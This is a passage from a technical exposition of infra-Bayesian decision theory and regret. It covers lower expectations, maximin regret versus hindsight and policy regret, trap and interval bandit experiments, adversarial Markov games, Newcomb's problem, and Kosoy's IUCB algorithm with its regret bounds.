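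In the urn example, a bet that gives reward r for red and k for black has the lower expectation h(r, k) = min(k, 0.25r + 0.75k). Betting half on red and half on black gives 0.5 for certain, so h = 0.5. The separate bets on red and black have lower expectations of 0 and 0.75, which average only 0.375. Because h is concave, the lower expectation of a mixture of bets is never below the weighted average of their lower expectations.

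Every h also satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and h never falls when rewards rise. Conversely, the theorem states that any concave function with these properties is the lower expectation of some infradistribution, provided it changes only a little when the rewards change a little. Two infradistributions with the same h differ only in pairs that never affect the minimum.

The pairs are the tangents of h. Just as a convex function is the maximum of its tangents, a concave function is the minimum of its tangents. The slope of a tangent is a scaled distribution m = λμ, and its height at f = 0 is the offset. The smallest offset that can go with m is

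b(m) = max over f of [h(f) − m·f],

which is a convex conjugate except for some changes of sign. An ordinary probability distribution has a linear h, whose only tangent is itself.

The entropy-penalized worst case is a good example because it contains no hard limit on what Murphy may do. Murphy may choose any distribution p over the outcomes but must pay KL(p, w)/η to move away from a reference distribution w, so

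h(f) = min over p of [E_p[f] + KL(p, w)/η].

This is the soft minimum of the rewards, by the duality formula for entropy. The pairs have λ = 1 and an offset of KL(p, w)/η. Exponential weights minimizes the same expression with losses in place of rewards, but there the learner chooses p, whereas here Murphy chooses p to lower the learner's reward. The offset limits how pessimistic the learner is.

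Suppose the outcomes are the two sides of a coin, w gives each a probability of 1/2, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With η = 1, h is 0.38. Murphy lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.27, which incurs a penalty of 0.11. Moving all the probability to tails would incur a penalty of 0.69, more than the expected reward of 0.5 under w. A larger η reduces the penalty for Murphy's moves and makes the learner more pessimistic.

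No credal set produces this h, because with a credal set, halving all the rewards halves the lower expectation. Here a bet that pays 0.5 for heads has a value of 0.219, more than half of 0.380. The rule is less pessimistic about small bets because Murphy has less to gain from them but incurs the same penalty for a given change in probability.

### Wald, Gilboa and Schmeidler

Pessimistic decision rules are much older than infra-Bayesianism. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss. His rule uses no prior, and in the three-arm example it chooses arm B.

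In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for maxmin expected utility. A person who satisfies them acts as if they had a credal set and chose the option with the highest lower expectation of utility. The theory accounts for a pattern Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single probability explains this, since red and black cannot both have a chance below one half in the second urn. If the person's credal set for the second urn contains every ratio, a bet on either color there has a lower expectation of 0, compared with 0.5 in the first urn.

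For a single choice among arms, the infra-Bayesian rule with credal sets is a case of maxmin expected utility. The credal set is the classical mixture, which gives arm C a range from 0.38 to 0.46 and so a value of 0.38. The two theories differ when the infra-Bayesian learner has offsets, either after an observation or in the initial infradistribution.

The entropy-penalized rule violates one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, which requires a preference between two options to hold when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure payoff. With the coin above, the rule prefers a sure 0.39 to the bet that pays 1 for heads, which it values at 0.38. Mixing each option half and half with a sure payoff of 0 reverses the preference. The sure option becomes 0.195, while the bet now pays 0.5 for heads, which the rule values at 0.219. Economists have studied rules of this kind since the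 2000s under the name variational preferences.

All these rules are pessimistic about reward, so they can choose differently from learners in adversarial bandits, which are pessimistic about regret. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.3 and another gives either 0.29 or 1, with no probabilities for the two cases. A rule that maximizes the lower expectation would choose the first arm, because its worst-case reward is higher by 0.01. But the first arm's regret could be 0.7, while the second's is at most 0.01, so a learner that minimizes worst-case regret would choose the second.

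### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They tested it on a two-armed bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and otherwise they pay 0. The agent does not know which arm is which. Each world is also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-looking arm sometimes pays −1000.

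The reported regrets imply that each game lasted 100 rounds and that the trap paid −1000 with probability 1 percent. In a safe world, playing the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret per round on average, and the highest regret reported for mostly safe worlds is 40. In a risky world, playing the trap adds 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6 per round, and the highest reported regret is 960.

All the agents' priors give each arm an equal chance of being the better one. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't, and evaluates each arm in whichever type of world is worse for that arm. Each type of world is a classical mixture over the two arrangements of the arms, and the infra-Bayesian agent's belief is the Knightian mixture of the two types. The greedy Bayesian agent plays the arm with the highest expected reward. The table gives the results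 over many sampled worlds, where regret is relative to an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a loss of 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
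| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The median regret of 9.6 equals the regret from playing the trap once. An agent has to play a little to find out which arm gives a reward more often, and then it avoids that arm.

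The greedy Bayesian agent with the wrong prior has a median regret more than 60 times as large. Its results are close to those expected from an agent that keeps playing the trap until it first receives −1000. The chance of this is 1 percent per play, so it happens within 100 rounds in 63 percent of games. Each play without a −1000 makes the agent slightly more confident that the world is safe.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the worse arm in nearly every round and has a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of keeping the Knightian uncertainty in a relatively safe setting.

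The size of the advantage depends on how wrong the prior is. If the chance of a risky world is ρ, the better-looking arm has an average reward of 0.7 − 10ρ and the other has an average reward of 0.3. The two are equal at ρ = 0.04. A greedy Bayesian agent that assigned a prior probability of 5 percent to a risky world would therefore avoid the trap once it knew which arm was which, even though the true share of risky worlds was 99 percent. The experiment compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents whose priors were on opposite sides of this threshold.

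The infra-Bayesian agent is cautious only because its designers did not specify the probability that the world is risky. Each type of world has exact probabilities, so giving the two types prior weights would have made the agent an ordinary Bayesian. The agent also cannot correct its pessimism by learning. Once it avoids the better-looking arm, it sees only the other arm's rewards, which have the same distribution in safe and risky worlds.

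## Why measure regret against the best guaranteed reward and not the best arm in hindsight?

An infra-Bayesian learner aims for the best worst case, so researchers usually measure its regret against that worst case. Let H be an imprecise hypothesis with the credal set H(a) for arm a. The maximin value is the highest lower expectation that any arm has under H:

V = maxₐ min over P in H(a) of E_P[reward].

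An arm that attains this value is a maximin arm. In the previous section's three-arm example, V is 0.45 if H1 is true, because of arm C, and 0.3 if H2 is true, because of arm B. The maximin regret is

T·V − the learner's expected total reward.

If H1 is true and a learner earns 40 over 100 rounds, its maximin regret is 5. If the environment is more favorable than the worst case and the learner earns 60, its regret is −15. Kosoy therefore considers the worst environment for the learner that the hypothesis allows. Measured this way, maximin regret is never negative, and it is 0 for a learner that plays the maximin arm in every round. The learner does not know at the start which hypothesis is true, so it has to find out which arm is the maximin arm.

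### With finitely many arms, low hindsight regret is enough

Hindsight regret can be defined in Kosoy's model, although she concludes that it can't. It requires a reward for every arm in every round, and her environment produces an outcome only for the arm the learner played. But an environment in her model is a rule that takes the history and an arm and returns a distribution from that arm's credal set. Applying this rule to all K arms in each round and drawing one reward from each distribution gives a row of a reward table. The row depends on the learner's past plays but not on its current draw. This is an adaptive adversary, and EXP3's regret bound holds against it.

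Suppose a learner's expected regret against every fixed arm is at most B, and let a* be a maximin arm.

1. Whatever happened before round t, the reward xₜ(a*) comes from a distribution in the credal set of a*, so its average is at least V.

2. Over T rounds, a* therefore has an expected total of at least TV.

3. The learner's expected total is at most B below that of a*, so it is at least TV − B.

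The learner's maximin regret is therefore at most B, which for EXP3 is √(2KT ln K) by the regret bound derived earlier. EXP3 uses no prior and no credal sets, so it doesn't need the true hypothesis to belong to a set specified in advance. Kosoy leaves finitely many arms to adversarial bandit algorithms and focuses on infinitely many.

Low maximin regret does not imply low hindsight regret. If a hypothesis allows every reward between 0 and 1 on every arm, V is 0 and no learner can fall short of it. A learner that always plays an arm giving reward 0 when another arm always gives 1 then has zero maximin regret but hindsight regret T. So maximin regret is informative only if the hypothesis rules something out.

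### Unknown matrix games

Auer and colleagues used the same argument in 2002 for a repeated game in which the learner picks a row of a matrix, an opponent picks a column, and the entry is the learner's reward. The value of the game is the highest expected reward that the learner can guarantee by randomizing over rows. A learner who knows the matrix can use linear programming to find a mixture that guarantees this value, but the learner in their paper knows only the number of rows and the range of the entries, and sees only its own reward.

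The optimal mixture earns at least the value on average against any column. Its total is a weighted average of the rows' totals, so the best single row in hindsight earns at least as much. A learner with low regret against that row must therefore come close to the value. With EXP3 tuned to T, the learner falls short of the value by at most √(2K ln K / T) per round, where K is the number of rows.

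Suppose the learner earns 1 if it guesses which side of a coin the opponent chose, and 0 otherwise. Always making the same guess guarantees only 0, but guessing at random guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, EXP3 averages at least 0.483 without knowing the rules. The opponent can have any number of moves, even infinitely many. Auer and colleagues suggest that when the payoff matrix is very large and its entries are small, their algorithm may be an efficient alternative to linear programming, even if the player knows the matrix.

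EXP3 reaches the value of the game because the opponent must move before the learner draws its row. In Kosoy's model, randomizing gains nothing, as explained earlier, so she compares the learner with the highest reward that any single arm guarantees.

A weaker benchmark can also allow faster learning. Suppose the opponent in the guessing game tosses a fair coin every round. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner earns 5,000 on average, which equals the value, but the luckier of the two guesses earns about 40 more on average, and this gap grows like √T. A learner that also sees the opponent's moves can guarantee regret against the value that grows more slowly than √T, which is impossible without seeing them. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, proved a bound that grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that treats uncertain entries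 optimistically and did better than EXP3 in their experiments on random games. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved a bound of order (ln T)² for every fixed finite matrix and every opponent, with a constant that depends on the matrix. Zhang also cites a 2026 result by Ito and colleagues with logarithmic regret against the best guarantee of a single row, which is Kosoy's benchmark.

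Thompson sampling can fail even against this weaker benchmark, as in an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues. The learner chooses between two options. If the opponent makes move 1, option 1 gives reward r and option 2 gives 0. If the opponent makes move 2, option 1 gives 0 and option 2 gives −1. The learner's prior gives r = 1 and r = −1 equal probability, and in fact r = 1. Option 1 then guarantees at least 0, which is the value of the game. The opponent always makes move 2, so the learner never finds out what r is. In half of all rounds, on average, Thompson sampling draws r = −1 and plays the best strategy for that case, which is to choose each option with probability 1/2. It therefore plays option 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses T/4 on average over T rounds.

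### The interval bandit

In an experiment by Aryal and colleagues, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the environment chooses the probabilities in each round. The probability of a reward of 1 is always between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The maximin value is therefore 0.4, and the infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2.

The paper compares the infra-Bayesian agent only with Bayesian agents that are certain of one particular pair of rates. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better always plays it, and can fall 0.5 per round behind the better arm, when the rates are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent plays arm 2 and can fall at most 0.3 per round behind, when the rates are 0.7 and 0.4. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also choose arm 2.

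They add that the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, and call this "the correct behavior under Knightian uncertainty". Their reason is that an unknown mechanism might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chooses it. The experiment doesn't include EXP3, whose guarantee covers this kind of mechanism. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's regret against either arm is at most 167.

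An even simpler rule can exploit arm 1. The learner starts with arm 1 and keeps a score, adding 0.6 after each reward of 1 and subtracting 0.4 after each reward of 0. If the score falls to −10 or below, it plays arm 2 from then on. The score is the learner's total reward from arm 1 minus 0.4 per play, and it never falls below −10.4. Arm 2's average reward is at least 0.4 per round, so this learner's expected total over 10,000 rounds is at least 3,989, whatever the environment does. The table compares the three learners' expected totals.

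| Learner | Guarantee for any allowed rates | Rates stay at 0.7 and 0.4 | Rates stay at 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| EXP3 | at least 3,833 | at least 6,833 | at least 7,833 |
| Arm 1 until the score reaches −10 | at least 3,989 | about 7,000 | about 5,000 |

Ignoring arm 1 is correct if only the guarantee matters. The environment can keep the rates at 0.3 and 0.4 throughout, so no learner can guarantee more than 4,000. But EXP3's guarantee is at most 167 lower, and EXP3 earns at least 2,833 more than a learner that ignores arm 1 if arm 1 stays good. The 167 bound also covers an environment that raises arm 1's reward to attract the learner and lowers it later. Knightian uncertainty about the rates is therefore not a good reason to ignore arm 1's rewards, at least in a game of this length.

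In short games the case for always playing arm 2 is stronger. Any learner in this bandit earns at least 0.3 per round on average, and EXP3's bound guarantees more than that only after about 277 rounds. The bound is also proportional to the range of the rewards, so it would be 1,001 times as large in the trap bandit from the previous section, where one arm can give a reward of −1000. A cautious agent has good reason not to experiment there.

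The table also shows that maximin regret hardly distinguishes between the learners. In the worst case, it is 0 for the learner that always plays arm 2, at most 11 for the one that keeps a score, and at most 167 for EXP3. When the rates stay at 0.7 and 0.4, their hindsight regrets are about 3,000, 0 and at most 167, respectively.

The score rule tracks only what arm 2 guarantees, so it misses the 0.8 that arm 2 yields in the last column. In general, protecting one arm in particular increases the worst-case regret against others. According to *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015), a learner with K arms and T rounds whose worst-case regret against one chosen arm is B must have a worst-case regret of order KT/B or more against some other arm. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and B = 10, this lower bound is on the order of 2,000.

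### Too many arms

Regret against the best arm in hindsight becomes useless if there are very many arms and nothing connects their rewards. With more arms than rounds, as is always true with infinitely many arms, the lower bound of Auer and colleagues on this regret is T/20. Linear and convex bandits avoid this by assuming that an arm's reward gives information about the rewards of other arms.

Kosoy's traffic-light example has no such regularity. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both, with lights at each crossing. An arm is a list of four numbers, the lengths of the red and green phases at each crossing. A driver who arrives at a random time meets a red light with probability r/(r + g), where r and g are the lengths of the red and green phases, and then waits r/2 on average, so the average wait over all drivers is r²/(2(r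 + g)). The learner's reward is minus the total waiting time, and each day it sees how many trips people made on each road.

A hypothesis fixes the expected total number of leisure trips but not how they split between the beach and the cinema. The table compares two settings with a 60-second cycle.

| | Uneven lights | Even lights |
|---|---|---|
| Red phase for beach traffic | 20 s | 30 s |
| Red phase for cinema traffic | 40 s | 30 s |
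| Average wait on the way to the beach | 3.3 s | 7.5 s |
| Average wait on the way to the cinema | 13.3 s | 7.5 s |
| Average wait on the crossing road, both lights | 16.7 s | 15 s |

With uneven lights, the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema and waits 13.3 seconds. With even lights, the wait is 7.5 seconds per leisure trip wherever people go, and traffic on the crossing road also waits less. The even setting has the better guarantee whatever the two totals are. The totals still matter for deciding, say, whether leisure traffic or the crossing road should get a longer green phase, and the learner can estimate them from the daily counts.

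The best setting in hindsight could be quite different. Kosoy allows drivers to change their behavior abruptly when the length of a phase crosses some threshold. For example, everyone might go to the beach if the red phase there lasted between 17.2 and 17.3 seconds, and the lights could then favor the beach road. The learner could discover this only by trying a setting in that range, because nearby settings give no evidence of it. No learner can guarantee low regret against such a setting, but low maximin regret is still possible. Kosoy proves a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a class of problems that includes this one.

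Kosoy presents maximin regret as a weaker notion, accepted in exchange for weaker assumptions. In the traffic example, she simply assumes that the city is satisfied with the fixed setting that does best under worst-case conditions. Whether that is reasonable depends on the problem. In her second example, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs each month, and one symptom depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. A guarantee seems natural to want in that case.

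### Games with states

In a Markov game, two players' actions determine both the reward and the next state. They play repeatedly, in episodes with a fixed number of steps. A policy specifies the learner's action in each state at each step. With 5 states, 4 steps and 2 actions, a policy consists of 20 choices, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. One could run EXP3 with a separate arm for each policy and scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. With K policies and T episodes, the regret bound is √(2KT ln K), but the regret can never exceed T anyway. The bound is smaller than T only when T exceeds 2K ln K, which is about 29 million episodes for this small game.

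Better algorithms exist if the next state follows fixed but unknown probabilities and an adversary controls only the rewards. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound for this case that grows with the number of states and actions instead of the number of policies. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound becomes informative after about 200 episodes of the game above.

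If the opponent also influences the next state, no algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight unless the number of episodes is exponential in their length. Tian and colleagues prove that, with m steps per episode and T episodes, there is a game in which any learner that does not see the opponent's actions has regret of at least the order of min(√(2ᵐT), T).

The game in the proof works like a combination lock. At each step the learner is in one of two states, labeled 0 and 1. In each episode, fair coin tosses decide which of the two states at each step lies on the winning path. From a state on the path, one action leads to the next state on the path and the other leads off it. The right action depends on the state's label and on a secret bit for that step, which is the same in every episode. Only a learner that stays on the path to the end gets the high reward.

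The learner sees the labels, but a coin decides which label is on the path, so the learner can't tell from them whether its last action was right. It can learn only from the reward at the end. With 20 steps, there are about a million possible combinations, and each failed guess rules out only one. A fixed policy with the right combination wins every episode, so the learner's hindsight regret grows in proportion to T until it finds that combination.

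A learner that fails to find the combination, however, need not have any regret against the maximin value. The opponent controls the transitions and rewards in this game and could withhold the high reward in every episode, so the learner cannot guarantee getting it. Tian and colleagues therefore propose measuring regret against the value of the game, and they give an algorithm whose regret by this measure is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

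Seeing the opponent's actions is not enough to compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that this remains infeasible even if the opponent picks from a limited number of policies. Regret of order √T is possible if the learner sees the opponent's whole policy and either the benchmark includes few policies or the opponent uses few. Even then, finding the right actions can take too much computation. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that learning the best response to an opponent whose actions depend on the history is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, which has no known efficient algorithm.

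### Adversaries that react to the learner

Hindsight regret has another weakness, as in the earlier example where the learner's first move decides all later rewards and the wrong move leads to zero reward but no regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the benchmark. It is the total reward of a fixed arm in an impossible situation, where the adversary reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner plays the fixed arm instead. A learner could even lower its regret by finding and repeating a move that makes the adversary give every arm a reward of 0.

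They replace the benchmark with what a fixed arm would have earned if the learner had played it from the start. Write xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the reward in round t after the sequence of plays a₁, …, aₜ. The policy regret is

maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σₜ xₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ)].

If the adversary is oblivious, policy regret is the same as ordinary regret. If it is adaptive, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. The proof uses the first-move example. Let a be the learner's most likely first arm, which it plays with probability at least 1/K. From round 2 on, the adversary gives reward 0 if the learner started with a, and 1 otherwise. The learner then loses at least (T − 1)/K on average compared with starting on another arm. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends this argument to games with states.

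EXP3 can have high policy regret even when no single move determines all later losses. Suppose the adversary runs a copy of EXP3 on the learner's moves and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability the copy assigns to that arm. With two arms, the learner's EXP3 probabilities settle near one half, and the learner loses about 1/2 per round. Both arms lose about the same, so the learner's hindsight regret is small. If the learner had always played arm 1, the copy's probability for arm 1 would have fallen toward 0, and so would the learner's loss.

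Low policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the learner's last m moves. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds. The learner plays one arm throughout each block and gives the block's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it were a single round. In each block only the first m rounds depend on earlier blocks. If the ordinary algorithm has regret at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

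τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For EXP3 with two arms, 10,000 rounds and m = 1, blocks of 25 rounds give a bound of about 1,258, compared with a bound of 167 for ordinary regret. As T grows, the best block length gives a bound of order T^(2/3), and a later lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible.

Low policy regret does not imply low hindsight regret either. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which rewards depend on the learner's last two rounds. If the learner played the same arm in both, playing it again gives a reward of 1/2 and switching gives 1. If it played two different arms, every arm gives 0. A learner that always plays arm 1 earns T/2, as much as any fixed arm would have earned from the start. Its hindsight regret is about T/2, because switching would have given 1 in every round. The paper also shows that when the opponent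 is another learner whose strategy changes slowly, as EXP3's does, low hindsight regret for both players implies low policy regret for both.

Maximin regret solves part of the problem because its benchmark, TV, doesn't depend on the learner's moves, so a learner gains nothing by making the other arms look bad. Maximin regret is also never larger than policy regret. Every environment the hypothesis allows gives the maximin arm an average reward of at least V after any history, including one in which the learner has played only that arm. The best fixed arm, played from the start, would therefore have earned at least TV. So maximin regret is low whenever either of the other two kinds of regret is low.

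For the same reason, maximin regret can miss losses that policy regret would count. In the first-move example, each arm may give a reward of 0 forever. A hypothesis that describes each arm by a single credal set must allow for this, so V is 0, and a learner that earns nothing has no maximin regret, even though another first move would have earned T. Under a richer hypothesis, in which starting with arm 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the guarantee is about T and the wrong first move counts as a loss. But the learner cannot have low regret under both this hypothesis and the opposite one, in which arm 2 is the right first move. Learning is possible in Kosoy's bandits because the maximin arm's guarantee is the same in every round, whatever the learner did before.

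In Newcomb's problem, a richer hypothesis does help. The agent takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a reward of 1. The opaque box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In the version that Aryal and colleagues tested, the predictor reads the agent's probabilities before the agent draws its action. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, always taking only the opaque box earns 9 per round on average, and always taking both earns 2.

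Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes would have earned 1 more in that round, so always taking one box has a hindsight regret of 1 per round and always taking both has none. An algorithm with low hindsight regret must learn to take both. EXP3's regret bound implies that it takes one box in at most about 1,830 of 10,000 rounds on average and earns less than 33,000, compared with 90,000 for always taking one box.

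The infra-Bayesian agent takes one box because it evaluates whole policies, and its hypothesis includes the predictor's response to each policy. The agent already knows the rules and has no Knightian uncertainty in this experiment, so its success doesn't come from pessimism. Measured against the 9 per round that the best policy guarantees, EXP3 falls short by more than 57,000. The earlier proof that EXP3 has low maximin regret does not apply because it requires an arm's guarantee to hold in every round, whatever else the learner does. Here the opaque box is usually full only for an agent that usually takes it alone.

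## How do infra-Bayesian learners achieve low regret?

The basic method for keeping maximin regret low is to be optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit its observations so far, picks the one with the highest maximin value, and plays its maximin arm.

With this method, the learner can incur regret only while it gathers evidence against the hypothesis it picked. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, its maximin value is at most that of the picked hypothesis. If the rewards match or exceed the picked hypothesis's maximin value, the learner has no regret, even if that hypothesis is false. If they fall short, the shortfall is evidence against the hypothesis, and the learner eventually drops it.

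In the earlier example with three arms, arm C's average reward is at least 0.45 under H1 but only 0.1 under H2, where the best guarantee is arm B's 0.3. An optimistic learner assumes H1 and plays C. If H2 is true, the rewards average about 0.1, and after about 20 plays the chance of such a low average under H1 is below 1 percent, so the learner drops H1 and plays B. By then it has lost about 4 in total relative to B's guarantee.

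The rule that maximizes the prior-weighted worst case can get stuck here if the learner applies it one round at a time. With equal priors, B is worth 0.3 and C is worth 0.275, so the learner plays B. B's average reward is 0.3 under both hypotheses, so the learner never finds out which one is true. If H1 is true, the learner loses 0.15 per round, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds. Applying the rule to plans for the whole game would make C worth trying, but there are far too many plans to compare.

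Optimism has long been standard for bandits whose arms have fixed reward rates. UCB1 and similar algorithms play the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the largest average reward still plausible for that arm given the data.

### IUCB

Kosoy's IUCB ("imprecise UCB") algorithm extends this idea to credal sets. In each round the learner plays an arm and sees an outcome, such as the day's trip counts in the traffic example. The arm and the outcome determine the reward. Each hypothesis is a list θ of Z numbers. The algorithm needs four assumptions.

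1. A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome. The credal set of an arm contains every distribution whose average satisfies the restrictions. To restrict the variance of a measurement as well, one can include its square in the outcome.
2. The restrictions are equations. This excludes hypotheses such as "this arm gives at least 0.7 on average", unless one can express them through other parts of the outcome.
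3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and the rewards of two outcomes never differ by more than the distance between them.
4. Each arm has W equations, which are linear in the outcome and linear in θ, and some possible outcome satisfies them all.

In the traffic example, the equations fix the average number of trips on the crossing road and the average total of beach and cinema trips, so W is 2. Z is 3 because the equations need a constant as well as the two unknown totals.

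IUCB works in cycles:

1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest maximin value, and take its maximin arm.
2. Play this arm repeatedly and keep the average outcome. For each remaining hypothesis, compute how far θ is from the nearest list of numbers whose equations the average outcome satisfies exactly.
3. Stop after τ plays if the largest of these distances is at least 2(Z + 1)c/√τ, where c is a constant that sets the margin for random error.
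4. Discard every hypothesis whose distance exceeds c/√τ, and start again.

Suppose that over 100 days the normalized trip counts average 0.30 for the beach and 0.32 for the cinema. The hypotheses that survive are those with a total near 0.62. The split between beach and cinema doesn't affect which hypotheses survive, because no hypothesis restricts it.

The regret bound follows in five steps.

1. The average of τ outcomes typically strays from what the true hypothesis allows by an amount of order 1/√τ. With a suitable c, the true hypothesis therefore survives every cycle with high probability, and the picked hypothesis guarantees at least V.

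2. Because the reward is convex, the average reward in a cycle is at least the reward at the average outcome. By the third assumption, this is at least V minus the distance from the average outcome to the outcomes that the picked hypothesis allows. The regret in the cycle is at most τ times this distance.

3. Until the learner stops, every remaining hypothesis is within 2(Z + 1)c/√τ of fitting the average outcome. Converting this into a distance between outcomes costs a factor of order 1/S, where S is a number explained below. The regret in the cycle is therefore of order Zc√τ/S.

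4. Each cycle makes the set of remaining hypotheses narrower in one direction by a factor of at least 2(Z + 1), which shrinks the volume of its convex hull by a constant factor. A convex set with a tiny volume must be nearly flat in some direction, and the argument then continues with one dimension fewer. The number of cycles is therefore of order Z², up to logarithmic factors.

5. If m cycles last T rounds in total, the sum of the √τ is at most √(mT). With m of order Z², the total regret is of order Z²c√T/S.

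The required c is of order R·W^(5/6), where R is another number explained below, so the regret is of order

(R/S) Z² W^(5/6) √T,

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term that doesn't grow like √T. The number of arms does not appear, because IUCB only ever plays arms that are the maximin arm of some hypothesis.

### What R and S measure

S measures the angle at which the equations of a hypothesis cut the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disk of radius 1 and a hypothesis requires the average outcome to lie on a certain line. S is 1 if the line passes through the center, 0.8 if it passes at a distance of 0.6 from the center, and 0.14 at a distance of 0.99. When the line crosses the disk near its edge, only a short piece of it lies inside, so an average outcome can be very close to the line but far from that piece. Its reward may then be much lower than the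 hypothesis guarantees, even though the evidence against the hypothesis is weak.

When there are finitely many outcomes, S can't be 0. It is 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, and at least 1/n if it fixes the probabilities of n logically independent events.

An error in the average outcome can make the true hypothesis θ appear to be off by up to R times as much, so the learner needs a margin c proportional to R to avoid discarding θ. This R is unrelated to the range of a regularizer. It is at most 2 if every hypothesis assigns each arm an exact average outcome.

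Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis shows that a bound of this kind must depend on both S and R. In one family of problems, S shrinks like 1/T, and every algorithm has regret of at least order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. For D = 21 this is T^0.9. As S goes to 0, the hypotheses in this family turn into inequalities, so one can't simply drop the assumption that restrictions are equations. In another family, with Z = 2, every algorithm has regret proportional to T when R is of order T^(3/2).

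The thesis also proves a regret bound that grows only like ln T for problems with a positive gap. Roughly, a positive gap means that if a hypothesis would lead the learner to an arm that is not good enough, that hypothesis and the true one allow clearly different average outcomes for the arm.

### Trading regret against information

IUCB depends on linear equations, but *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) analyzes arbitrary sets of imprecise hypotheses. It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses with exact probabilities. The idea is that in every round, a good learner should either have low regret or gain information that distinguishes between hypotheses.

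The learner has a forecast P̂(a) of the outcome distribution for every arm a, and we need to measure how well a hypothesis fits it. For exact probabilities, the usual measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σₒ √(μ(o)ν(o)),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For coins with heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, it is 0.021. For two credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use an asymmetric distance from Ψ to Φ:

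D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This distance is 0 when Φ contains all of Ψ. For example, if a hypothesis allows any heads probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the squared distance from a forecast of 0.5 to the hypothesis is 0, while the squared distance from the hypothesis to the forecast is 0.021. The first distance is the relevant one because a forecast of 0.5 is not evidence against the hypothesis.

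Write V(H) for the maximin value of hypothesis H and r̂(a) for the expected reward of arm a under the forecast. The robust decision-estimation coefficient is

dec(ε) = min over p of max over w of Σ_H w(H) Σₐ p(a) [V(H) − r̂(a)],

where the weights w must satisfy

Σ_H w(H) Σₐ p(a) D²(P̂(a) → H(a)) ≤ ε².

The learner chooses the arm probabilities p. An opponent then gives the hypotheses nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1. The opponent favors hypotheses that guarantee more than the learner expects to earn, but the learner's own plays must not make these hypotheses easy to tell apart from the forecast. The weighted sum of their squared distances from the forecast can be at most ε², so a hypothesis whose squared distance exceeds ε² can still be included with a smaller weight. For example, the opponent can give a weight of 1/2 to a hypothesis with squared distance 2ε².

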